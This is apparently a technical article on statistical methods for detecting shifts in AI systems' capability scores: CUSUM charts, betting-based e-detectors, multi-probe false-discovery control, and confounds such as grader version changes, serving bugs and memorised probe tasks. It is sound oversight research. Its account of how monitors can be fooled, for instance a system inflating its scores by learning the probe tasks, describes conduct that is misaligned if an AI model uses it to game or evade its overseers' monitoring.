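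While the assessment is under way, the detector can keep running without a reset. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) compares three CUSUM charts on a simulated series with a shift that lasts from observation 20 to 60. A chart that returned to zero after each alarm raised four separate alarms. One with no reset and no upper limit signalled continuously from observation 33 to 86, because it had accumulated so much evidence by the time the shift ended. With a cap at twice the alarm threshold, the signal lasted from 33 to 66. An operator using a capped CUSUM would therefore see fairly quickly if a gain had disappeared, for example after a developer rolled back an update.

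Repeatedly resetting the baseline can allow small losses to accumulate. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a regulator that approves updates to a diagnostic model if they are not much worse than the last approved version. Each update was slightly worse on one of two measures and improved the other by a smaller amount. After many approvals, the model was clearly worse than the original on both measures, which the paper calls "bio-creep". Policies that compared each update with all previously approved versions limited this decline.

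Dangerous capabilities can creep upwards in the same way. If an operator accepts a 5-point rise as minor at each of five assessments, the pass rate will have gone from 20% to 45%. The operator can prevent this by running two CUSUMs on the same scores, one that restarts from the latest assessed level and another whose ceiling stays fixed unless someone separately decides to raise it.

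## Tests that hold without a model of the noise

CUSUM and the Bayesian detectors need a model of how much the scores vary, and if that model is wrong, their false-alarm rates can be badly wrong too. CUSUM's guarantee requires the likelihood ratio (before taking the logarithm) to average 1 when nothing has changed. If real scores vary more than the model allows, very high scores occur more often than it predicts, which raises the average above 1.

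The normal CUSUM for the mixed probe set adds up passes above 12.5 per run and raises an alarm at 5.5. With independent attempts, its mean time to false alarm is roughly 2,000 runs. If the operator overlooks a shared run effect with a standard deviation of 3 points, the likelihood ratio averages about 3.6 when there is no change. The mean time to false alarm then drops to roughly 270 runs, below the 365 that the threshold was supposed to guarantee. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it drops to about 60 runs.

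Tests based on betting avoid this problem by assuming much less about the scores.

### A bet against the baseline

The claim to be tested is that the mean score is at most m. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim on every run. If x_t is the score of run t, as a fraction between 0 and 1, the operator's wealth becomes

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ(x_t − m)), with W_0 = 1

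Scores above m increase the wealth and scores below m reduce it. The constant λ sets the size of the bet. It has to lie between 0 and 1/m, so that even a score of zero can't make the wealth negative.

If the claim is true, x_t − m averages zero or less, so the multiplier averages at most 1 and the operator can't expect the wealth to grow. This holds for any distribution of the scores. The operator may use earlier scores to choose λ, but has to fix it before each run. Otherwise the operator could bet only on runs that scored above m, and the wealth would grow even if the claim were true.

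This wealth is an example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and that averages at most 1 under the claim, whatever rule the operator uses to decide when to stop. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 turns it into a test:

P(W_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose the operator stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the claim were true and this happened more than 5% of the time, the average final wealth would be more than 1, which is impossible. So when the claim is true, the chance of ever raising an alarm at 20 is at most 5%, however often the operator looks.

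In the invented series from the CUSUM example, the pass rate rises from 20% to 30% at run 9. Run 1 has 9 passes, a score of 0.18. With m = 0.20 and λ = 4, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × (0.18 − 0.20) = 0.92, so the wealth falls to 0.92. The 12 passes on run 2 multiply the wealth by 1.16, to 1.07, and the 7 passes on run 3 multiply it by 0.76, to 0.81. After run 8 the wealth is 0.95. The six runs after the change raise it to 5.8, and four more runs with 15 passes each would take it past 20.

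### What the operator still has to assume

The scores have to be bounded, which pass rates always are, and the mean of each score, given everything observed before it, has to be at most m. The scores don't have to be independent or follow the same distribution from run to run.

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) tested for an improvement in the average points margin of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average was at most −1 before the improvement, although the margin's mean and variance both changed between seasons. When they replayed eight seasons of games, their method raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

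The condition on the mean must hold each day given the earlier scores. A run effect that varies independently from day to day doesn't violate it, however large the effect is. But if a server runs fast for a week, the expected score after two high scores is above m even though the capability hasn't changed. An error in m also violates the condition. If the true baseline is 21% and the operator sets m to 20%, the multiplier averages 1.04 instead of 1.

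A lasting shift in the grader violates the condition. Suppose a new grader accepts some answers that the old one rejected, and the measured pass rate rises permanently from 20% to 24%. The multiplier then averages 1.16, and the wealth typically grows from 1 to 20 in about 24 runs. The resulting alarm correctly detects a rise in the mean score, but it is not evidence of new capability. Separate bets on how the grader scores a fixed set of answers can help identify the cause.

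### Starting a new bet at every run

A single bet is slow to detect a late change, as is Wald's test without its lower boundary. The multiplier averages 1 at a 20% pass rate, but a loss followed by an equal gain still reduces the wealth (multipliers of 0.8 and 1.2 together give 0.96). With equally hard tasks and λ = 4, the wealth typically shrinks by nearly 3% per run, to about 0.0003 after 300 runs. It must then grow more than 60,000-fold to reach 20.

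Shin and colleagues solve this by putting one new unit of money into a fresh bet at every run and adding up the wealth of all the bets. They call the total an *e-detector*. If every bet uses the same λ, the operator needs to store only the total:

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λ(x_t − m)), with M_0 = 0

Raising an alarm when M_t reaches γ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ runs. Each run adds a one-unit bet, and if the claim is true, no bet grows on average, so the average total at the alarm can't exceed the average number of runs. The total at the alarm is at least γ, so the average number of runs is also at least γ.

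| Run | Passes | Multiplier | Single bet from run 1 | Sum of all bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.40 | 1.14 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 11 | 1.08 | 1.23 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 6.1 |
| 7 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 14 | 1.32 | 1.25 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.48 | 1.85 | 18.1 |
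| 11 | 12 | 1.16 | 2.15 | 22.1 |
| 12 | 15 | 1.40 | 3.01 | 32.3 |
| 13 | 13 | 1.24 | 3.73 | 41.3 |
| 14 | 17 | 1.56 | 5.82 | 66.0 |

With γ = 365, the e-detector is still far from an alarm on run 14, when the CUSUM raised its alarm. If every later run had 15 passes, the e-detector would raise an alarm on run 19.

The guarantee also limits early false alarms, which a minimum on the mean time to a false alarm would not do by itself. Saha and Ramdas (2026) note in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that the chance of a false alarm within the first n runs is at most n/γ.

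Keeping the largest bet instead of the sum gives a version of CUSUM, and Page's original rule is the special case in which the multiplier is a likelihood ratio. At the same threshold, the sum never raises an alarm later than the largest bet. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when the operator doesn't know the score distribution well enough to calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM. An operator unsure of the best λ can divide each new unit among several values and add up the results. Counting only the wealth of the λ that has done best so far would generally invalidate the guarantee.

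The e-detector lacks the lifetime limit on false alarms that Ville's inequality provides. To keep that limit, the operator has to split one unit of money among all the bets, so later bets start with less. Under one split that Saha and Ramdas suggest, a bet that starts on run 300 gets about 0.00004 units. It has to grow roughly 450,000-fold to reach 20, which takes more than twice as long as the 365-fold growth needed in the e-detector. In their setting, the average delay is infinite under any lifetime limit, because the alarm always has some chance of never coming.

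Some related methods don't require a known baseline. Shekhar and Ramdas (*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, 2024) start a new running interval for the mean at every observation and raise an alarm when the intervals no longer have any value in common. Saha and Ramdas calculate the e-detector's total for every possible baseline and raise an alarm only when the smallest total is above the threshold. Both methods also respond to falls.

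### What the weaker assumption costs

The table compares detectors on the mixed probe set after a rise from 20% to 30%. The delays are approximate and apply to a change that comes before the first run.

| Detector | Delay | Mean time to false alarm, independent attempts | Mean time to false alarm, 5-point run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM that ignores run effects | 2.9 runs | About 2,000 runs | About 60 runs |
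| CUSUM with a threshold set for a 5-point run effect | 4.4 runs | Over 100,000 runs | About 365 runs |
| E-detector on run scores, λ = 4 | About 15 runs | At least 365 runs | At least 365 runs |

When CUSUM's model is right, it is about five times as fast as the e-detector. When the model leaves out a large run effect, CUSUM is just as fast but gives a false alarm every two months. An operator who knows the size of the run effect can correct the threshold and still detect the rise in fewer than five runs. The e-detector is for an operator who doesn't know the size of the run effect, as is likely after only a month of baseline runs.

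A better choice of λ wouldn't close the gap. In *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove that if a detector's guarantee covers every distribution on [0, 1] with a mean of at most m, its worst-case average delay can't be shorter, for large γ, than about

ln γ / KL_inf

where KL_inf is the average logarithm of the multiplier after the change, with the best possible λ. They also construct an e-detector that reaches this limit. In the example, KL_inf is about 0.38 per run, so the limit is about 15 runs.

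This is because the guarantee has to cover every system whose mean is at most 20%, even an unusual one that scores 30% on two days out of three and zero on the third, which averages 20%. A score of 30% is common for such a system, so it can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5. If an operator sets m to 22% to leave a margin for error in the baseline, the limit rises to about 21 runs.

The extra delay compared with CUSUM is much smaller for a capability that starts near zero. If the pass rate rises from 2% to 12%, a typical score is six times the baseline. The same formula then gives a delay of about 3.5 runs, while CUSUM takes about one.

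The operator can also recover speed by making a slightly stronger assumption. Betting on each attempt separately, with m = 0.20 and λ = 0.625, multiplies the wealth by 1.5 for a pass and 0.875 for a fail. These are the likelihood ratios in Wald's test for a rise to 30%, so the bet is as fast as the CUSUM for equally hard tasks. But it requires each attempt's chance of passing to be at most 20% given the earlier attempts in the same run, and a shared run effect breaks that condition.

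A less demanding option is to set an upper limit on the noise. If the tails of the score distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the rate in Saha and Ramdas gives a first-order delay of 2σ² ln γ / Δ² for a rise of Δ. With σ = 8 points, well above the sampling noise, a 10-point rise takes about 7.6 runs to detect. The guarantee then holds under a moderate run effect, but not under an arbitrarily large one.

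### An audit that compares two language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to a company or regulator that wants to know whether a model still behaves like the version it approved. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ. Each new pair of scores, b and b′, then multiplies the wealth by

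(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The network's output is between −½ and ½, so the multiplier is never negative. The *tolerance* ε is the largest difference between the score distributions that the auditor will accept. Dividing by e^ε keeps the multiplier's average at or below 1 whenever the difference is smaller than ε. For pass/fail scores, this difference is at most the difference in pass rates, so a tolerance of 0.05 would allow the pass rate to rise or fall by at least 5 percentage points.

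The main experiments measured toxicity. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. With a tolerance just large enough to allow for a change in sampling settings, it also detected all five versions of Llama 3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks.

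A translation experiment is closer to capability monitoring, because it involved a gain. It compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model. Llama 3's average translation score was 0.168, and Aya 23's was 0.297. The tolerance allowed for the improvement that Llama 3 gets from examples in its prompt. The test detected the difference after 100 samples in nearly all of 32 repetitions. In a similar comparison of larger models, it detected nothing in 600 samples, but the tolerance was about eight times as high because examples in the prompt helped the larger Llama so much.

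To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself 24 times, using up to 4,000 samples. The betting test gave one false alarm in 72 comparisons. A conventional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every batch, gave four. The difference is in the expected direction, but the counts are too small to show much. The tolerance is hard to set because the estimated distance between some pairs of models kept growing as the network got more training data.

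Like Wald's test, this one evaluates a single version, so it doesn't detect changes in a system that keeps learning. The paired design is still useful because a slow server or a new grader that affects both versions equally doesn't count as evidence of a difference. It requires running a saved copy alongside the live system, which doubles the testing.

### Learning what to bet on

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies an e-detector to text and images, where the operator may not know in advance what will change. Before each new item arrives, the method trains a classifier to distinguish recent items from older ones, and bets that the new item will resemble the recent ones. The classifier's score for the new item replaces x_t, and its average score on a calibration set of 30 earlier items replaces m.

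The method was tested on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambience rose from 52% to 88%, and on bird photographs in which the share of yellow bills or white crowns rose. A third dataset came from an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, and covered the 60 days before and after the vendor updated its model on 25 February 2026. On the clinical notes, every version of the method that learned what to measure had a shorter average detection delay than every monitor with a fixed measure.

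Which version detected a change fastest depended on the change. For the reviews, the fastest version used yes/no questions proposed by a language model, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. For the clinical notes, versions that used numerical representations of the whole text were faster, probably because the update had changed the overall structure of the drafts. All of these were abrupt changes in content, so the results don't show how quickly the method would detect a gradual gain in capability.

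Because the calibration average is an estimate, the false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. In simulations with no change, the mean time to false alarm fell below its target only when there were ten calibration items and the target was 10,000 observations. This looks more encouraging than the earlier results on short baselines, but each mean is taken over many calibration sets, so some of those sets could still produce false alarms too early.

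## Watching many probes at once

An operator worried about dangerous capabilities will probably want to watch many of them, each with its own probe set and CUSUM (together called a "probe" here). Every extra probe is another source of false alarms, and a single update or slow server can move many scores together.

### How false alarms multiply

Suppose the operator runs 40 independent probes a day, each with a mean time to false alarm of 365 days. Together they produce an average of 40/365 false alarms a day, or about one every nine days. The chance of at least one in a 30-day month is 1 − e^(−30 × 40/365), or about 96%. If every alarm triggers a full assessment, the operator runs about 40 unnecessary assessments a year.

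If the model of the scores is correct, a probe with the threshold of 5.9 gives a false alarm about every 1,800 runs on average, well above the guaranteed minimum of 365. Forty such probes would together give a false alarm about every 45 days.

To guarantee 365 days for the whole group of 40 probes, each probe needs a guarantee of 40 × 365 = 14,600 days. That raises each threshold by ln 40, or about 3.7, from 5.9 to 9.6. By the first-order formula, the delay in detecting a rise from 20% to 30% grows from 4.2 runs to 9.6/1.41, or about 6.8. The delay grows slowly as more probes are added. With 400 probes, the threshold would be 11.9 and the delay 8.4 runs.

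### Limiting any false alarm, or the share that are false

The ln 40 increase is a form of the Bonferroni correction, applied to the number of probes instead of the number of looks. In a single batch of 40 tests, the correction keeps the chance of any false positive (the *familywise error rate*) below 5% by treating only p-values below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, as significant.

Teams that monitor the data entering a deployed model face the same problem. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares false alarms in five common detectors, which check each new batch of data against a reference set. The population stability index gave frequent false alarms on small batches but became much steadier above about 200 samples. Three other detectors, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, fluctuated at all batch sizes but were more reliable than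 the index on small ones. A Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real changes. The paper studied shifts in input data, not capability scores, but a run of 50 tasks is in the range where the index gave frequent false alarms.

The main alternative to Bonferroni limits the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of reported changes that are false. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for a monitoring library, describes Bonferroni as the more conservative of the two. In the usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the operator sorts the 40 p-values, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most r × 0.05/40, and reports the r tests with the smallest p-values. A single change needs a p-value of at most 0.00125, but five changes can be reported together if all their p-values are at most 0.00625. If nothing has changed,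 every reported change is false, so the procedure also limits the chance of any false positive.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used this procedure to compare checkpoints. They had trained two small Qwen3 models to judge whether they could solve a problem before attempting it, and wanted to know whether this training had changed the models' ability to solve problems. They had the models attempt each of 490 maths problems and 722 coding problems 32 times, before and after training. With two trained versions of each model, this gave 4,848 comparisons. An uncorrected 5% threshold could have produced up to about 240 false positives. With the correction, they found 32 changes, all in coding.

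The researchers point out that the other 4,816 comparisons could include changes the test missed. With 32 discoveries, the procedure's cut-off is a p-value of about 0.0003. To meet that cut-off, a problem that a model had never solved in 32 attempts would need at least 12 successes after training. If the true pass rate rose from zero to 20%, the model would reach 12 successes only about 2% of the time. A problem solved in half the attempts before training would need 30 successes out of 32 afterward.

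The averages suggest that the tests missed some changes. For one trained version of the smaller model, average success on coding rose from 56.2% to 57.8%, but the tests flagged only three problems. Three problems out of 722 can move the average by at most 0.4 points, so the rest of the rise came from noise or from changes too small to detect by testing each problem separately. An operator with 40 probes of 50 tasks each should therefore test the 40 scores first, then look at the 2,000 individual tasks to find where a change occurred.

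### Why a batch procedure fails at the first alarm

The self-assessment researchers ran all their tests once, on finished checkpoints. A monitoring operator tests every day and acts when an alarm comes, so the data determine when the operator reads the results. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that in this setting no rule with a finite mean time to false alarm can guarantee an ordinary limit on the false discovery rate. If nothing has changed, such a rule still raises an alarm eventually, and everything it reports then is false, however long the alarm took.

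They demonstrated the problem with a method from *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, which applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a group of CUSUM charts at every step. In simulations of 100 unchanged streams, the chance of a false alarm was about 5% at each of observations 100, 200 and 400, as intended. But an operator who waited for the first alarm would have received a false one within 400 observations in 91% of the simulations.

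Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore divide the error rate by the average length of monitoring and call the result "error over patience". If a rule keeps this ratio at or below α, an operator who stops after an average of B runs has an error rate of at most αB. With α = 1/365 and an average of 30 runs, the limit is about 8%. An operator who wants a 5% limit over a 90-day trial would set α to 0.05/90.

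Their method gives each probe an e-detector, such as the summed bets described earlier or the likelihood-ratio form of CUSUM, which is e^S. It then reports the r probes with the largest values, where r is the largest number for which all of those values are at least

K / (αr)

With K = 40 probes and α = 1/365, a single probe has to reach 14,600 (S = 9.6), the same threshold as with Bonferroni. Five probes together have to reach only 2,920 each (S = 8.0), and ten have to reach only 1,460 each (S = 7.3).

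Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared this rule with others on 100 simulated streams, some of which rose by half a standard deviation at observation 101. The delay is the number of observations until a rule was flagging 80% of the changed streams at once:

| Rule | False alarm within 400 observations if nothing changes | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no correction for their number | 97% | 61 | 68 |
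| Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| False discovery rule | 3% | 85 | 77 |

The false discovery rule identifies most of the changed streams much sooner than Bonferroni does, but its first alarm comes only slightly earlier. In a similar simulation with 50 changed streams, the first alarm came after an average of 29.3 observations, compared with 30.0 for Bonferroni. The rule is therefore most useful to an operator who has to decide which capabilities to assess after a large update. The guarantee covers only one change per probe, so errors from successive rounds of monitoring would add up on a system that keeps changing.

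*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025), by Lee, Chen and Li, offers another method for an operator who reviews the probes only on fixed dates. It limits the false discovery rate at each fixed time, even if streams join or leave the group, which would suit an operator who adds probes as concerns arise. In its basic form, the method divides each e-detector by the number of runs so far to produce an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. The threshold for S therefore rises with time. With 40 probes and a 5% limit, a single probe needs S = 10.1 after 30 runs and 12.6 after a year.

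The strictest option limits the false discovery rate no matter when the operator stops monitoring. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that e-processes achieve this, though later changes take longer to detect, as they do with a single probe. With one of their weightings and a 5% limit, a rise from 20% to 30% at run 300 in a single probe would take about 13 runs to detect, instead of 6.8.

### Pooling the evidence

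Sometimes the operator only needs to know that something has changed, because any alarm leads to the same broad assessment. The simplest rule raises an alarm when the largest CUSUM passes the threshold, as in the 40-probe example. Another combines all the probes into one statistic. The better choice depends on how many probes change.

Suppose an update raises the pass rate on all 40 probes from 20% to 22%, so that each probe averages 11 passes instead of 10. Even a CUSUM designed for that rise gains just 0.061 per run on a single probe, and would take roughly 150 runs to reach the threshold of 9.6. The total number of passes rises from 400 to 440 out of 2,000, and a CUSUM on that total gains 2.44 per run. It needs no correction for multiple probes, so its threshold is 5.9, which it reaches in about 2.4 runs.

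Now suppose one probe jumps from 20% to 50% and the other 39 stay the same. The CUSUM on that probe, designed for a rise to 30%, gains an average of 6.8 per run and typically crosses the threshold of 9.6 on the second run. The total rises only to 415 passes, and the CUSUM on the total rises only when a run has more than about 420, so it would raise an alarm only by chance.

The total is bad at detecting this change because low scores on the unchanged probes cancel out high scores on the changed one. *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) adds up the separate CUSUM statistics instead. Because of the resets, low scores on an unchanged probe can't cancel out a rise on another. The probes also don't have to change at the same time, which suits a system whose stored memories take effect only when it retrieves them.

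Mei proved that this sum has the shortest possible delay for every combination of affected streams as the permitted false-alarm rate becomes very small. According to *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014), the result assumes independent streams with fully specified distributions before and after the change.

At realistic false-alarm rates, the sum can still be slow, because the unchanged streams contribute noise. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, simulated 100 streams with a rise of one standard deviation in some of them. They set every rule's mean time to false alarm to about 5,000 observations. The average delays were:

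| Streams that changed | Largest statistic | Sum of CUSUMs | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The mixture is Xie and Siegmund's own rule for a change in an unknown few streams. It starts from a guess, p₀, at the fraction of streams that will change. For each possible starting time, it computes

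Σ ln(1 − p₀ + p₀ e^(ℓ_k)),

where ℓ_k is the log-likelihood ratio of stream k since that time, using the size of rise that best fits the data. The rule then takes the largest of these sums. With p₀ = 0.1, a stream with ℓ = 1 contributes only 0.16, while one with ℓ = 8 contributes 5.7. Weak evidence, which is mostly noise, therefore counts for little, while strong evidence from several streams still adds up.

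The table uses p₀ = 0.1. The rule still works if this guess is moderately wrong, but Xie and Siegmund suggest running two versions together if the true fraction could be very small or very large. When one of 400 streams rose by 1.5 standard deviations, the pair (p₀ = 0.02 and 0.33) needed 17.8 observations to detect the change, compared with 23.3 for a single version.

Unlike Mei's sum, the mixture assumes that all the affected streams change at the same time. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2016) avoids that assumption by modifying Mei's sum. Its schemes ignore every CUSUM below a cut-off, subtract the cut-off from each one, or add up only the few largest.

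None of these pooled alarms shows which probes have changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that evidence from other probes can't justify naming a particular one. But pooled alarms can be much faster than rules that flag individual probes. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in 25 of 50 streams and compared two methods with similar mean times to false alarm. The sum of CUSUMs took 8 observations to raise an alarm, while the false discovery rule took 27 to flag its first stream.

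### Probes that move together

The ln 40 correction doesn't require the probes' scores to be independent, and they are unlikely to be, since all 40 probes test the same system. If nothing has changed, the total of e^S over all 40 probes averages at most 40 times the number of runs, however the scores are related. This follows from the same reasoning as the e-detector's guarantee. An alarm requires a total of at least 14,600, so a false alarm takes at least 365 runs on average.

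The one condition is that each probe's model must remain correct given the earlier scores on all the other probes. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give an extreme example in which one stream reveals the next value of another. Something similar could happen if the operator ran some probes in the evening and the rest the next morning on the same slow server.

The operator can get a slightly faster alarm by adding up e^S over all the probes and raising an alarm when the total reaches 14,600, instead of waiting for one probe to reach 14,600. By the same argument, the guarantee is still 365 runs. If every probe is at S = 6, each contributes about 403 and the total is about 16,100, so the alarm sounds even though no probe is near the 9.6 it would need to raise the alarm alone.

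Correlation makes the correction stricter than necessary. If all 40 probes always moved together, they would raise false alarms together, and thresholds of 5.9 would give the group a mean of 365 runs before a false alarm. According to Seldon's documentation, the false-positive rate with correlated tests can be lower than intended by a factor of up to the number of tests. An operator with enough baseline data could set a lower threshold by simulation, drawing whole days from that data at random so that scores from the same day stay together.

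Real changes are likely to be correlated too, because one update alters the weights the system uses on every probe. A general improvement in reasoning might raise most of the scores slightly, and the sum or the mixture is better suited to detecting that. The largest statistic is better suited to a change that raises only one score, as a stored solution method might.

Shared run effects are the main danger for pooled tests. With 2,000 attempts a day, sampling noise in the average score is only 0.9 points. Suppose a shared run effect with a standard deviation of 3 points moves all 40 probes together. Averaging over probes doesn't reduce this effect, so the standard deviation of the average rises to 3.1 points. If the operator overlooks the effect, a CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 20% to 22% gives an alarm on any day when the average is about 3.4 points above normal, which happens about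 one day in seven. If the operator allows for it, that rise takes about 29 runs to detect instead of 2.4. The effect on a single probe is much smaller, because its sampling noise is 5.7 points and the shared effect increases the total only to 6.4.

Liu and colleagues recommend modelling the normal relationship between streams and monitoring what the model leaves unexplained. For capability probes, a simple version is to subtract each day's average across all probes from every score. This removes a run effect that moves all the probes equally and brings the noise in a single probe back to about 5.6 points. It leaves a jump in one probe almost fully visible but completely removes a rise shared by every probe.

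The operator should therefore keep a separate CUSUM on the average, with a threshold that allows for the run effect. Adding this detector to the other 40 raises each threshold by only 0.02.

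## When the score changes but the capability has not

An alarm from a change-point test is evidence that the scores have changed, but it doesn't show why. A lasting change in the system, the tasks, the test software, the servers or the grader can shift the scores. Finding the cause takes other evidence, most of which is easy to collect from saved answers, logs and a frozen copy of the system.

### A different grader

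A program can check the answers to some tasks. Other tasks, such as writing an experimental plan, call for judgement, and operators often use a language model to grade the answers. If the grading model changes, identical answers can get different scores.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score shifted by 19 to 133 points in all five comparisons between an older and a newer version of a model. Three of the newer versions were stricter and two were more lenient. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 caused the largest shift, which would make students appear to get 133 points worse with no change in their writing.

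More serious changes in a grader can leave the average score nearly unchanged. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score several hundred research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient on both weak and strong proposals, by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. The newer Gemma model was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so its average changed little. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each one. Recalibration can correct the average after a uniform shift like Qwen's. After a change like Gemma's, the operator has to rescore the old answers or keep the old grader, and a grader like the newer Mistral model is unusable.

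A change in the grader is easy to detect because the changed grader gives different scores to old answers. Scores on tasks that a program checks stay the same.

### Test software and servers

Changes to the test software can also raise scores. In Anthropic's experiment with memory and processing limits, going from three times the strictest limits to no limits cut infrastructure failures by only 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. A count of failures doesn't fully reveal such a change, so the log should also record the time limits, memory limits and software versions for every run.

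The product built around a model can change while the model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default reasoning level, a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no problem with the instruction, but broader evaluations later showed a 3% drop.

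The API, which gives developers direct access to the model, was unaffected. A probe that used the API would have missed all three changes, and a probe run through Claude Code would have missed the bug unless it left sessions idle. Running the same tasks through both the API and Claude Code helps distinguish product changes from model changes.

Faults can also occur in the servers that run the model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025:

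- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).
- From 25 August, a server misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.
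- A software update on the same day triggered a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A 50-task probe set would probably have missed it too. Even if the routing error had made every affected attempt fail, a 20% pass rate would have fallen only to 19.8% at first and to 16.8% in the worst hour, which is well within the random variation of one run. Overlapping faults are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two bugs on 9 September, and the full account eight days later listed three.

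These faults lower scores, so if the operator collects the baseline during one, the repair will look like a gain in capability. Garbled text and results that differ between servers suggest a serving fault, so the operator should save the raw answers and, where possible, record which server produced each one. Anthropic's routing error tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same wrong server, so it could affect every step of one agent's attempt and none of another's.

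### Tasks the system has seen before

A learning system can improve on the probe tasks without improving at anything else. Cursor, for example, trains Composer on its users' sessions, and such a pipeline can't separate probes from other sessions if they arrive through the ordinary service. The tasks, the system's attempts and any reply that indicates success can then become training data. A system with stored memory may also save an answer during one run and look it up in the next. Running a fixed probe set daily gives the system about 30 chances a month to learn each task.

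Exam boards face a similar problem when people who have taken a test pass the questions on. Chen, Lee and Li (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, assume that a fraction π of test takers know the answer to a leaked question and that the others do no better than before. If the normal pass rate is ξ, the new one is

(1 − π)ξ + π

If the system would pass 20% of the tasks without remembering any answers (ξ = 20%), remembering the answers to only 12.5% of them (π = 12.5%) raises its pass rate to 30%. In the running example, remembering the answers to six or seven of the 50 tasks would look like the 10-point rise that the operator wants to detect.

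Chen and colleagues warn against monitoring the raw percentage of correct answers, because it also rises when a more able group takes the test. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the current group's ability from questions that nobody has seen before.
2. Use each reused question's known difficulty to predict how many people should get it right.
3. Divide the difference between the actual and predicted percentages by its standard error.
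4. Use the result to update the probability that the question has leaked, with a rule similar to Shiryaev's.

The method then flags as few questions as possible while keeping the expected share of leaked questions among the unflagged ones below a limit, such as 1%. Other researchers have used a separate CUSUM for each question.

*Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* reports that most methods for identifying individual cheats also rely on comparing new questions with reused ones. In a test where 15 of the 28 questions had leaked, one method identified 80% of the people with advance knowledge and wrongly flagged 3% of the others.

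The same comparison works for probes. The gain on unseen tasks estimates how much the system has really learned, and a reused task whose score rises much more than that has probably leaked. But many people answer each exam question, while a probe task may get only one attempt per run, so finding the leaked tasks requires repeated attempts at each one.

Some gains from repeated tasks reflect real capability. The method that GPT-4o stored for Game of 24, for example, would also work on new puzzles. If a probe teaches the system a general method like this, the operator has helped to create the capability.

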